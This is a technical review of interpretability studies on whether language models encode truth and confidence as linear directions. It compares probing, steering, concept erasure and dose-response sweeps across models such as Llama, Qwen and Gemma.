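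Tran also trained a probe on right and wrong answers only, then applied it unchanged after the user's next message. When Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer, the score rose on 79 of 80 questions. The answer was equally wrong both times, so truth doesn't explain the rise. Growing confidence could explain it, but stated confidence fell in these conversations. The repetition itself may also have affected the score, since the second copy of an answer has the first copy in its context. On four of the other models, the pattern did not hold on questions outside the probe's training data.

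In the forecasting study, Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article from the prompt or added a misleading one, and recorded how the probe's output and the model's stated probability changed. The two changes had a rank correlation of 0.64 and went in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases. Because the comparison is within each question, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the correlation. The probe was trained only on whether forecasts came true. However, a new article can change the forecast as well as the confidence in it, and the probe's output would also change then if it only distinguished good forecasts from bad ones.

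A less prominent experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closest to such a measurement. They took 300 questions from each of two datasets, showed each question to Qwen2.5-7B with one right and one wrong option, and recorded the activations after each option's letter. For every question, they subtracted the activation for the wrong answer from the one for the right answer. They averaged these differences over four-fifths of the questions to get a direction, without using any information about the model's confidence. They then projected the remaining differences onto this direction. The projections rose with the log-odds the model gave the right answer.

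Every activation difference in this experiment is right minus wrong, so the trend can't come from the labels. It could still come from a binary feature that depends only on which answer the model favors, since the projections would be positive when the model favors the right answer and negative when it favors the wrong one. The differences also became longer as the gap between the two answers grew, which such a feature would not explain. But their length includes everything that changes between the two activations, such as how unexpected the letter was. Plotting the projections only for questions where the model favors the right answer would show whether the score still rises with confidence.

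## Interventions that test which directions the model uses

A probe's score can rise perfectly with the model's confidence even if the model may not use the probe's direction to produce its answers. A probe can use anything in the activation, while later layers respond only to what their weights pick up. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, for example, the position vector works as a truth direction for a probe only because false texts produce longer activation vectors. Adding more of the position vector before normalization would push the probe's score toward "true", but it would also lengthen the activation vector. Normalization would then shrink the prediction of the correct attribute, as it does in a false text.

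Real models also contain truth signals that probes can read accurately at layers where steering has little effect. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) trained probes at ten depths of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 28 of 32, the best probe still had an AUC of 0.94. Yet adding the mean difference at that layer, scaled to a tenth of the activation's length, changed the model's preference for true answers over false ones only a fortieth as much as the same relative change at layer 10. Any use the model makes of this information probably happens before layer 28.

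### Pushing statements from false to true

The simplest way to test whether a direction matters is to steer the activations along it at a chosen layer and set of tokens. Researchers compare the output with that of an unsteered run and with that of a run steered in a random direction, since any large change to the activations will change something in the output. If steering along the chosen direction changes the answers but random steering doesn't, the direction is sufficient to influence them.

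When Marks and Tegmark did this in 2023, they first had to find out which activations to push. They gave Llama 2 13B two labeled statements followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and copied in activations from a run where the city was Toronto, for one token and one layer at a time. The copies that made the answer "TRUE" more likely came from three places: the name of the city, the end of the statement, and the last token before the answer. The activations at the end of the statement seemed to contain a verdict on the whole statement, so Marks and Tegmark intervened there:

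1. Train a probe on one dataset, such as the statements about cities.
2. Scale its direction so that adding it once gives the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one.
3. Show the model Spanish–English translations, and add the vector to the false ones or subtract it from the true ones.
4. Record D, the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

For false statements, the size of the effect is

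(D_pushed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false).

If D is −0.8 for false statements, +0.8 for true ones and +0.4 for false ones after the push, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the push did not change D, and an effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
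|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

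Shifting the model's activations by a fixed vector derived from statements about cities reversed most of its true-or-false judgments about Spanish vocabulary. This is hard to explain if the model represents truth purely nonlinearly, because a shift along one direction should then have no consistent effect.

Among the probes trained on true and false statements, the mean difference had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, although all the probes classified the translations about equally well. Part of its lead comes from the scaling in step 2. If a probe's direction has a cosine of c with the mean difference, a vector only c times as long as the mean difference's produces the required change in the probe's own score. The component of that vector along the mean difference is then only c² times as long, or 0.16 times for a cosine of 0.4. The low values for logistic regression in the 13B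 model may therefore partly reflect a weaker intervention.

In the last row of the table, a mean difference computed from likely and unlikely text also made the model label many false statements "TRUE", even though it classifies true and false statements poorly overall. True translations are also more probable text than false ones, so pushing a statement toward "plausible" could easily produce the same answers as pushing it toward "true". Negated translations would have distinguished these two effects, but Marks and Tegmark intervened only on the plain ones. They also could not explain why adding reversed number comparisons to the training data made the mean difference more accurate on the translations but much weaker as a steering vector in the 13B model.

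Steering along the truth vectors from *How Context Shapes Truth* also flips the models' outputs. But these vectors mix truth with the instruction to support or refute, so steering may just change which instruction the model follows.

Cho and colleagues steered models while they wrote free answers to 617 TruthfulQA questions, a more demanding test than choosing between two labels. They added the logistic-regression direction, scaled to length 1, to one layer's activations at every token. Without steering, 56% of Qwen2 7B's answers were wrong. Steering five units toward "incorrect" raised this to 61%, and steering five units toward "correct" lowered it to 52%, a total shift of 9.1 percentage points. Random vectors shifted the rate by 0.8 points, and vectors orthogonal to the probe shifted it by 0.3. Across six models, the shift from steering with the probe direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0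 points.

The direction influences what the model writes, but the push toward "correct" fixed only about 25 of the 617 answers. The drop in errors doesn't look like the sharpening in the answer-basin study, where steering strengthened whichever answer the model already preferred, because sharpening shouldn't help much on questions the model mostly gets wrong.

### Erasing a direction and swapping its contents

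A direction can be sufficient to change an answer even if the model normally relies on something else. Concept erasure tests for this dependence. Take a vector v of length 1 and replace every activation h with

h − (v · h)v,

which sets the component along v to zero and leaves everything else alone. If v is (1, 0), the activations (3, 2) and (−1, 2) both become (0, 2). Researchers can then train a new probe on the erased activations to see what information remains, or run the rest of the model on them to see how its answers change.

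Cho and colleagues removed one direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. They chose the direction with linear adversarial concept erasure, which searches for the projection that makes a linear classifier perform as poorly as possible. In all five models they tested, the AUC for detecting correct answers fell to between 0.48 and 0.51, which is about chance. They conclude that the direction is necessary for detection.

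Cho and colleagues tested the probe after the erasure but did not report how the models answered, so the result doesn't show that the models need the direction. The probe was also almost certain to fail, because removing a single direction is enough to make the two class averages equal, and no linear probe works after that. Cho and colleagues point out that a model that spread truth over eight dimensions would give the same result as one that used a single dimension. The model could still answer correctly after the erasure, for example by using a nonlinear trace of truth in the same activation or a copy at another token.

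To count the dimensions, they used distributed alignment search, which swaps part of one activation for the corresponding part of another:

1. Choose a number of dimensions k, and start with k perpendicular directions, stored as the columns of a matrix R.
2. Take the activation h_a for a correct answer and h_b for an incorrect one.
3. Replace the part of h_a inside the k dimensions with the corresponding part of h_b, which gives h_a − RRᵀh_a + RRᵀh_b.
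4. Check whether the prediction flips from correct to incorrect, and adjust R so that such swaps flip it more often.
5. Repeat the search for other values of k, and compare the results.

A swap has an advantage over steering because the inserted values come from a real activation, so they can't be larger than any the model produces. The search is also more flexible than a probe because training selects directions by their effect on the prediction instead of their correlation with the labels.

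The best subspace dimension, k, was 1 for GPT-2 Large, 3 for Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, and 5 for the smallest GPT-2. Cho and colleagues infer that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. Five dimensions were enough to reach the best score, but a sixth could still carry some of the effect. A 32-dimensional subspace can contain the best five-dimensional one, so a perfect search with unlimited data would do at least as well with 32. But the AUC fell by 0.009 to 0.034 between the best k and k = 32, probably because larger subspaces are harder to fit.

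The flip may have been in a probe's output and not in the model's own answer, since Cho and colleagues report an AUC for "predicted correctness". If so, the small number of dimensions is unsurprising, because a linear probe's output depends on position along a single direction, and swapping one dimension is always enough to reverse it.

### Cones of truth directions

*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the answer-basin study, erased directions and recorded the models' own answers. Five Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models answered "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, which the models almost always judged correctly.

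They wanted to know whether several perpendicular directions could each control these answers, and whether mixtures of them would work too. Given perpendicular vectors v₁, …, v_k, a cone is the set of all sums λ₁v₁ + … + λ_k v_k whose coefficients are zero or positive, leaving out the zero vector. In two dimensions, it is the quarter of the plane between v₁ and v₂. A numerical search looked for vectors that met three conditions:

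- Adding the vector to a false statement makes the model answer "Yes".
- Erasing it from a true statement makes the model answer "No".
- Erasing it hardly changes the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

Yu and colleagues then drew 64 random directions from inside each cone, erased each one at every layer and token, and counted how many truthful answers became untruthful. In Qwen2.5 7B, every answer switched for cones of one to five dimensions. In Gemma 2 9B, at least 97% did. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the share fell from 100% with one or two dimensions to 27% with five. The search worked best at 60–75% of the models' depth.

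These results show that erasing a direction can change the model's answers, which the probing result after erasure could not show. They also seem to conflict with the limit of five causal dimensions, since a five-dimensional cone works almost perfectly and nobody tested a sixth dimension. But the two methods count different things, because a search over thousands of dimensions may find vectors that can control the answer even though the model doesn't normally use them to represent truth.

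The vectors may represent agreement rather than truth. Both training conditions pair "true" with "Yes" and "false" with "No", so a vector that makes the model agree would satisfy them equally well. With unrestricted output, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the vectors do more than promote one English word, but we would expect this from an agreement vector too. Asking "Is this statement false?" would help to distinguish the two, since adding a truth vector should then produce "No", while adding an agreement vector should still produce "Yes".

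Yu and colleagues also compared the vectors in each cone with the mean difference. In Gemma 2 9B, one vector per cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the mean difference, and the others had cosines of about 10⁻⁹. They take this as a sign that the mean difference captures only one aspect of truth, but the near-zero values almost certainly come from how the search constructs the vectors, since even unrelated vectors rarely have cosines this close to zero. Yu and colleagues note that finding several directions that work doesn't prove that the model represents truth nonlinearly. All the vectors in a cone lie in a linear subspace, as the several-directions structure would predict.

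### From a premise to its conclusion

The answers "TRUE" and "Yes" come directly after the statement, so shifting activations along a truth direction could change which word the model outputs without changing anything it infers. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether shifting one sentence's representation along a truth direction also shifts the representation of another sentence that depends on it.

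Schouten and colleagues used prompts that contained a school science question, some premises and a possible answer. One question asked when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises stated that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, each followed by "is correct". These premises entail the answer "December" and contradict "June". In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, they moved the premises' activations at the word "correct" and the period after it toward the false end of a truth direction. Then they measured the answer's position along the same direction.

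The probe's probability for entailed answers fell by at most about ten percentage points, and its probability for contradicted answers rose. Attention did not merely copy the push from the premises to the answer, because then both kinds of answer would have moved toward false. The model must have combined the position of the premise with the relation between the two sentences.

The effect is modest compared with that of the premises themselves. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, adding the premises raised the mean-difference probe's average probability for entailed answers from 0.50 to 0.86. Schouten and colleagues therefore describe truth directions as one of the mediators of inference. In the same model, even an unrelated premise changed the probe's score about 60% as much as a relevant one, so not every link between sentences in these activations is logical.

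As in the experiment by Marks and Tegmark, the direction found by logistic regression had a weaker effect than the mean-difference direction. Here all the shifts to the activations had the same length, so scaling can't explain the difference in effect.

### Why the best probe may be a poor steering vector

The gap can arise even when truth is perfectly linear. In the earlier example with formal and informal sentences, formality adds +2 or −2 to both coordinates. If truth instead adds +3 or −3 to the first coordinate, true statements lie at (5, 2) and (1, −2), and false ones at (−1, 2) and (−5, −2). Each class lies along a line that slopes up to the right, with the true statements to the right of the false ones. The mean difference points straight to the right, from the center of the false statements to the center of the true ones.

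The best boundary between the classes runs parallel to the streaks, so the best probe is perpendicular to them. It points along (1, −1), which cancels the effect of formality.

Suppose that later layers determine truth from the first coordinate alone, whose sign is right for all four statements. A push of length 1 along the mean difference raises that coordinate by 1. An equal push along the probe's direction raises it by only 0.71 and also lowers the second coordinate. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a probe can cancel many disturbances at once. If it gave equal weight to the truth coordinate and to eight others used for cancellation, a push of length 1 along its direction would raise the truth coordinate by only 0.33.

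The outcome depends on how later layers use the activation. If they also subtracted the second coordinate from the first, a push of length 1 along (1, −1) would change the result by 1.41, while a push of the same length along the mean difference would change it by only 1. Finding the best steering direction can therefore also show what later layers respond to.

Sadeghi and Becker searched the range between the two directions. With Σ for the covariance of the activations within each class, Δμ for the mean difference and I for the identity matrix, their directions are

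w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for correlated variation and, with enough data, gives the Fisher discriminant, the covariance-corrected mean difference that Marks and Tegmark used. When λ is large, Σ has little effect and the result is the mean difference. In the example with formal sentences, a λ near 0 gives (1, −1), a λ of 4 gives (2, −1), and a very large λ gives (1, 0). Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance per dimension within a class, which is 4 in that example. They used 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference.

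They steered along each direction at six strengths and measured the side effect on the model's next-token predictions for 200 ordinary sentences from Wikipedia. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They then compared the steering effects using, for each direction, the strength that gave the same small side effect, so no direction could appear more effective just because it disturbed the model more.

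Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, they measured the change in the log-probability of the true answer to a TruthfulQA question relative to the most likely false one. For comparison, they measured the change in the odds of positive against negative words for sentiment, using Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. The ranges in the table include every direction whose result was within one standard error of the best.

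| Concept | Model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 |

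In every row, the best steering direction lies closer to the mean difference than the best probe does. Near λ = τ, the probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but steering truthfulness with them had only a fifth to two-thirds of the effect of steering with the mean difference. Cho and colleagues steered with a logistic-regression probe, so their shift of 9.1 points may understate the influence of the truth signal.

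Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with a coarser set of six directions. Steering worked best with directions nearer the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference had no useful steering effect. For sentiment, intermediate directions steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference itself. Most of that advantage disappeared when the probe and the steering experiment used the same texts, but the best probe and the best steering direction still differed in all six combinations of model and concept.

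A simple calculation suggests that later layers behave like those in the example that read only the first coordinate. If the answers respond only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference, the relative steering effect should be the cosine between the push and the mean difference, multiplied by the relative push strength that the side-effect limit allows. At the probe end, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. For truthfulness at λ = τ, this predicts 0.38 in Llama and 0.33 in Qwen, not far from the measured 0.21 and 0.25. In Gemma, the calculation predicts 0.33 but the measured value was 0.64, so other parts of the push must also matter there.

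Choosing directions by their AUC as truth probes can exclude ones that affect the model's behavior. Gemma's mean difference had an AUC of only 0.596, barely above chance, because the activations within each class vary so much along it. Yet intervening with it changed Gemma's preference for true answers about as much as Qwen's mean difference changed Qwen's.

All the truthfulness results come from TruthfulQA, which supplied both the directions and the test questions. The side-effect limit applies only to neutral sentences, so two directions that disturb those equally may still disturb the answers to questions by different amounts. But the separation held up when Sadeghi and Becker rotated the activations toward each direction instead of adding a vector. Directions closer to the mean difference again steered the model better in the four cases where the rotation was strong enough for a comparison.

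They also confirmed that steering vectors and probes change differently under a change of coordinates, as Yao and colleagues had derived. They used neutral text to fit a linear map M from one model's activations to another's, and a separate map back. A steering vector should be transformed by M, and a probe by the transpose of the return map. When they transferred Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness as a steering vector, it had 62% of the effect of Llama's own mean difference in Llama and 69% of the effect of Qwen's own in Qwen. When they transferred it as a probe, it steered both models slightly in the wrong direction.

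## Interventions that vary the size of the push

Pushing activations by a single amount can show that a direction affects a model's answers, but not whether the effect grows steadily or appears suddenly. Marks and Tegmark added a vector of one fixed length, so their results fit any curve that passes through the answers with and without the push. Pushing by many amounts gives a dose-response curve. The log-odds should change steadily if the later layers respond in proportion to the push, and jump if they apply a cut-off.

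### Why plots of probability mislead

Suppose each push adds exactly 2 to the log-odds that a model calls a statement true.

| Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −6 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| −4 | −2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The effect is linear in log-odds, but it looks like a switch when plotted as probability, because the curve stays near zero, climbs steeply and then levels off. A small push of δ in log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01δ at p = 0.99.

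With more than two possible answers, a token's probability can rise and then fall even when steering changes the logits linearly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how next-token probabilities change when steering of strength α adds αM(z) to the logit of each token z. A token's probability rises only while its M(z) is above the current probability-weighted average of M. That average never falls as α grows, because its rate of change is the variance of M. A token that steering favors moderately can therefore gain probability at first and then lose it to a token that steering favors more.

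For example, let the logits of "No", "Yes" and "Certainly" start at 0, −2 and −6, and let each unit of steering add 0, 1 and 2 to them. The probability of "Yes" is 0.12 without steering, 0.58 at a strength of 3, and 0.12 at a strength of 6, but its log-odds against "No" rise by 1 with every unit. A sweep should therefore record the log-odds between two fixed answers.

Averaging over statements can hide a threshold. Suppose the log-odds for each statement jump from −4 to +4, but at a different push size for each one. If those sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the average log-odds rise in a straight line. Researchers can plot each statement separately, because a single run of the model gives the log-odds for a single prompt.

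Summary figures also lose the shape of the response. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures the effect on the right scale, the difference between two logits, at seven multiples of the steering vector from −1.5 to 1.5. It fits a straight line to the averages and reports the slope, along with the share of items that steering moves the wrong way, which the average would hide. But a steady climb and a sudden jump can have the same slope, and a good linear fit doesn't rule out a curve. On that seven-step grid, a pure switch in the middle would give an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight line. An S-curve in probability, running from log-odds of −3 to +3, would give 0.98.

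*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B along directions for five moral concerns, such as care and fairness. For three of them, a straight line fit the model's response to steering strength with an R² above 0.97. Those responses were probably gradual rather than abrupt, but a shallow S-curve would fit about as well as a line.

A related problem is that two directions can have equal effects at one strength and unequal effects at another. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) uses two terms from pharmacology to describe this. Potency is how small a dose produces half the maximum effect, and efficacy is how large that maximum is. Suppose one direction has a maximum effect of 1 and reaches half of it at a dose of 1, and another has a maximum of 2 and reaches half of it at a dose of 3. If both follow the standard saturating curve, maximum × dose/(dose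 + half-dose), each has an effect of 0.5 at a dose of 1, but at a dose of 3 the effects are 0.75 and 1. The paper's own dose-response fits rejected a proportional response, so a ratio of effects measured at one strength would not hold at another.

### Steering as a change in prior belief

The most detailed model of such curves comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They propose that a model has some degree of belief in a concept, that examples in the prompt supply evidence for it, and that steering changes its prior probability. The log-odds of the concept are then

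log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the multiple of the steering vector, N is the number of examples, and b is the starting point. The constant a sets the strength of steering, while γ and α describe how evidence accumulates with diminishing returns. The formula has no threshold, and a push adds the same amount whatever the prompt.

Bigelow and colleagues studied personas rather than truth: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of moral nihilism. Each prompt asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that merely promoted "Yes" would have had no overall effect. The examples before the question all gave answers that matched the persona.

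They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12 with mean-difference vectors, using 33 multiples (m) from −10 to 10 and up to 128 examples. As m increased, the probability of a matching answer followed an S-curve, roughly straight between −1 and 1 and flatter beyond. To test the formula, they fitted it to most of the multiples and predicted the results for the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. The fits covered only multiples from −3 to 3.

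The formula also explains how behavior can change suddenly without a threshold. With invented values of a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the persona becomes more likely than not after 16 examples without steering, after 9 with m = 1, and after 4 with m = 2. At 9 examples, moving m slightly above or below 1 changes which answer is more likely.

The best evidence for a proportional response is that one value of *a* worked for every number of examples. Adding examples changes the starting log-odds, so the same push had about the same effect on the log-odds from many starting points. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 prompts, and they note that their model describes these averages better than the raw data. If each prompt switched abruptly at its own push size, and those sizes had a bell-shaped spread, the average would follow nearly the same S-curve. Extra examples could shift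 all the switching points together, so finding the same value of *a* doesn't rule this out. The correlation is also between probabilities, many of which were close to 1, where even large differences in log-odds barely change the probability.

The pattern did not hold for very large pushes, where the probability of a matching answer drifted back to 0.5 even after many examples. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that belief may be linear only in part of the activation space, though the pushes may simply have disrupted the model. In another small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

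### Sweeps along truth and confidence directions

Few studies have reported a full curve of a truth direction's effect against the size of the push. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the clearest example. The correct answer on each trial was either 1 or 0, and the model often answered falsely. The experiment added multiples of a direction for the true value, with the same sign on every trial. When the true value was 1, the share of truthful answers rose from 0.365 at a push of −1.37 times the activation's length, through 0.419 without a push, to 0.524 at +0.69. The share did not keep rising steadily at larger positive pushes.

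In log-odds, these three shares are −0.55, −0.33 and 0.10. They rise by about 0.17 per unit of push on the negative side and 0.61 on the positive side, so the response increases with the push, but not linearly. However, the shares are fractions of trials and don't give the model's log-odds on any single trial. The steeper rise on the positive side could mean that more trials happened to lie just short of the point where the answer changes.

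When the true value was 0, no answers were truthful at any push in either direction. Either complete insensitivity to the push or a proportional response could produce this result. An increase of 0.42 in log-odds would raise a probability of 0.419 to 0.524, but would raise a probability of 0.001 to only 0.0015.

A second direction, fitted to data from "ally" contexts, had no effect on these trials at pushes up to 0.69 of the activation's length, but at −1.37 the model answered 57 of 496 trials truthfully. If all the trials had the same log-odds, a straight line could fit both results only if the log-odds were below about −10 with no push and rose by about 6 per unit of push. That slope is ten times the steepest one along the first direction, so a straight line seems unlikely. But the trials may differ in their log-odds, and a push longer than the activation itself could change answers by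 disrupting the model.

Other studies tried several strengths without publishing the curve. *How Context Shapes Truth* reports the combination of layer and strength that reversed the most labels. Without background text, the best combination reversed every label in SmolLM3 and at least 98% in Mistral, but between 45% and 100% in Qwen. Most of Qwen's best results came at a strength of 50, the largest listed, so a greater strength may have reversed more labels. Sadeghi and Becker used six strengths and a log-probability measure, which is close to what the test requires, but they did not analyze the shape of the curves.

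The smoothest published relationship between steering strength and behavior is for confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) built steering vectors for Gemma 3 27B by contrasting two groups of questions. In one group, the model was much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining, and in the other it was not. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push toward high confidence, and its correlation with steering strength was −0.99.

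This shows that the average changes gradually with strength, but not whether it changes linearly in percentages or in log-odds. Halfway through the sweep, a straight line in percentages would pass through 37%, and a straight line in log-odds would pass through 28%. The log-odds line would also have a correlation of about −0.99 with strength. Individual questions could still switch abruptly at different strengths. The study also found that the push raised confidence in the real answer options and lowered confidence in abstaining, so it changed more than the final choice.

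### Why the starting point matters

Sadeghi and Becker's experiment on abstention shows that the same push can have different effects on different questions. They gave three models 4,000 short factual questions from PopQA and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each model gave one greedy answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, and five random samples. When none of the six answers was correct, a wrong greedy answer counted as an uncertain error if at most two of the samples repeated it, and as a confident error if at least four did.

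They then steered toward "unknown" using the mean difference in activations between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one.

| Model | Rise in abstention on uncertain errors | Rise on confident errors | Rise on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 points | 5 points | 7 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 points | 4 points | 3 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 points | 2 points | 1 point |

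The same shift in log-odds could explain why steering seems barely to work on the confident errors and to work very well on Llama's uncertain errors. Suppose the push adds 2 to the log-odds of abstaining on every question. A greedy answer changes only when abstaining becomes the most likely option, so the answer changes on a question that starts at −1 but not on one that starts at −5. The rise in abstention then measures how many questions started within 2 of that threshold.

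The result therefore doesn't favor a threshold over a graded signal. Greedy decoding adds its own cut-off at the output, whatever happens inside the model. The effect also wasn't entirely specific to the direction. A random push with the same side effect on neutral text raised abstention on uncertain errors by 7, 9 and 1 points, and stronger random pushes also affected uncertain errors more than confident ones.

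Stronger steering did increase abstention on confident errors, but it also increased abstention on correct answers. When the push was 0.4 times the activation's length, Llama's abstention rate rose by 40 points on confident errors and 33 points on correct answers. The direction may also reflect abstention more than knowledge, because the model had abstained on 68% to 92% of the questions without a correct answer.

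### Plateaus in the later layers

Some experiments do find abrupt responses that the softmax can't explain. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations A and B of two prompts at the last token after the first layer. They replaced A with the mixture A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final activation had moved from its original position.

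For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the areas where the output barely changes stable regions. For similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' most likely next words showed the same jump between flat regions. Logit differences are in log-odds, so the jump was not an artifact of plotting probabilities.

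Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and with more training, and the curves for models with random weights were nearly straight lines. After layer 7, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

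Later studies have measured these plateaus in different ways. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates an activation toward a chosen direction without changing its length, and records the smallest angle at which the response in later layers exceeds a set threshold. It measures the response well after the rotation because earlier work had found that plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the rotation and the measurement. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) measures how quickly the output changes as the activation rotates. It finds that natural activations lie in separate basins, divided by barriers where the output changes rapidly, while artificial activations generally share one basin. Steering creates artificial activations, so a large push may move an activation into a region that natural activations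 never reach.

A possible cause is massive activations, a few entries in an activation that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that these entries can keep an activation far from the boundaries where neurons switch on or off. When they set the six largest entries to zero in Pythia-160M, the number of these boundaries near a typical input rose from 2,483 to 3,256. The share of predictions that survived an adversarial attack fell from 6.6% to 1.0%, whereas zeroing six random entries lowered it only to 6.1%.

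This may explain why small disturbances do little harm, but it doesn't fully explain a plateau. If no neuron switches, the output changes at a steady rate instead of staying flat. Janiak and colleagues also found that hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer switched as the output crossed a single boundary between stable regions.

Plateaus could make a graded truth signal look like a threshold signal. Suppose three false statements have scores of −4, −2 and −1 along the truth direction, reflecting the model's confidence, and the later layers change their answer only when the score passes zero. Every dose-response curve is then a step, even though the stored scores are graded. The steps come at pushes of 4, 2 and 1, so they still show the differences between the scores. If each activation instead sits in a plateau where any push shorter than 3 has no effect, all three steps come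 at 3 and no longer show those differences.

If the later layers applied a hard cut-off, so that the model's answer depended only on which side the score fell, its log-odds would take just two values even without steering. A model that gives many levels of confidence must therefore have a softer cut-off or produce those levels in some other way.

None of these plateau experiments pushed along a truth direction. They moved from one prompt's activation to another's, which changes everything that differs between the two, while steering changes only one component. True and false versions of a statement share most of their wording, as did the similar prompts, whose curves were nearly straight. But when a question follows, the two versions lead to opposite answers, and in that way they resemble the dissimilar prompts.

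### Ceilings, rescaling and damage

Even on the log-odds scale, a curve can flatten because normalization rescales the activations. If we add a push of length a at right angles to an activation of length 1, then rescale the result to length 1, its component along the push is a/√(1 + a²). This is 0.0995 for a push of 0.1, so the response to small pushes is almost exactly proportional. The component is 0.71 for a push of 1 and 0.97 for a push of 4, and it never exceeds 1.

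In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the largest pushes were well beyond the proportional range. By this calculation, doubling a push from 0.69 to 1.37 increases the rescaled component by only 42%. A push of 1.37 also shrinks everything else in the activation to 59% of its original size, including any information the model has computed about the question. A curve could therefore level off or reverse even if the later layers responded in exact proportion to the truth signal.

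Large pushes can also damage the model's answers more generally. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering coefficients from 1 to 20 on a range of personas and styles. As the coefficient increased, the intended trait usually became stronger and then weaker, while the answers' coherence and relevance fell steadily, approaching zero at the largest coefficients. A plot of the trait alone would hide this loss of coherence and suggest that the model responds only to a narrow range of pushes.

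*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports the share of valid responses at each strength, which stayed above 88% up to a strength of 2 and fell below 68% at 4. This check is even more important in an experiment that only compares the log-odds of "true" and "false", because those log-odds can be computed even when the model would produce neither word.

### A sweep that could separate the explanations

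These explanations predict different curves for individual statements when the output is in log-odds.

| Explanation | Curve for one statement | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers respond in proportion | Straight | The slope is the same from every starting point |
| Later layers apply a cut-off | Flat, then a jump, then flat | The jump comes at the same probe score wherever the statement started |
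| Each activation sits in its own plateau | Flat near the start, then a jump | The jump comes after the same distance from every start, and random pushes also have little effect at first |
| Normalization limits the push | Straight, then gradually flatter | The curve straightens when plotted against the rescaled component |
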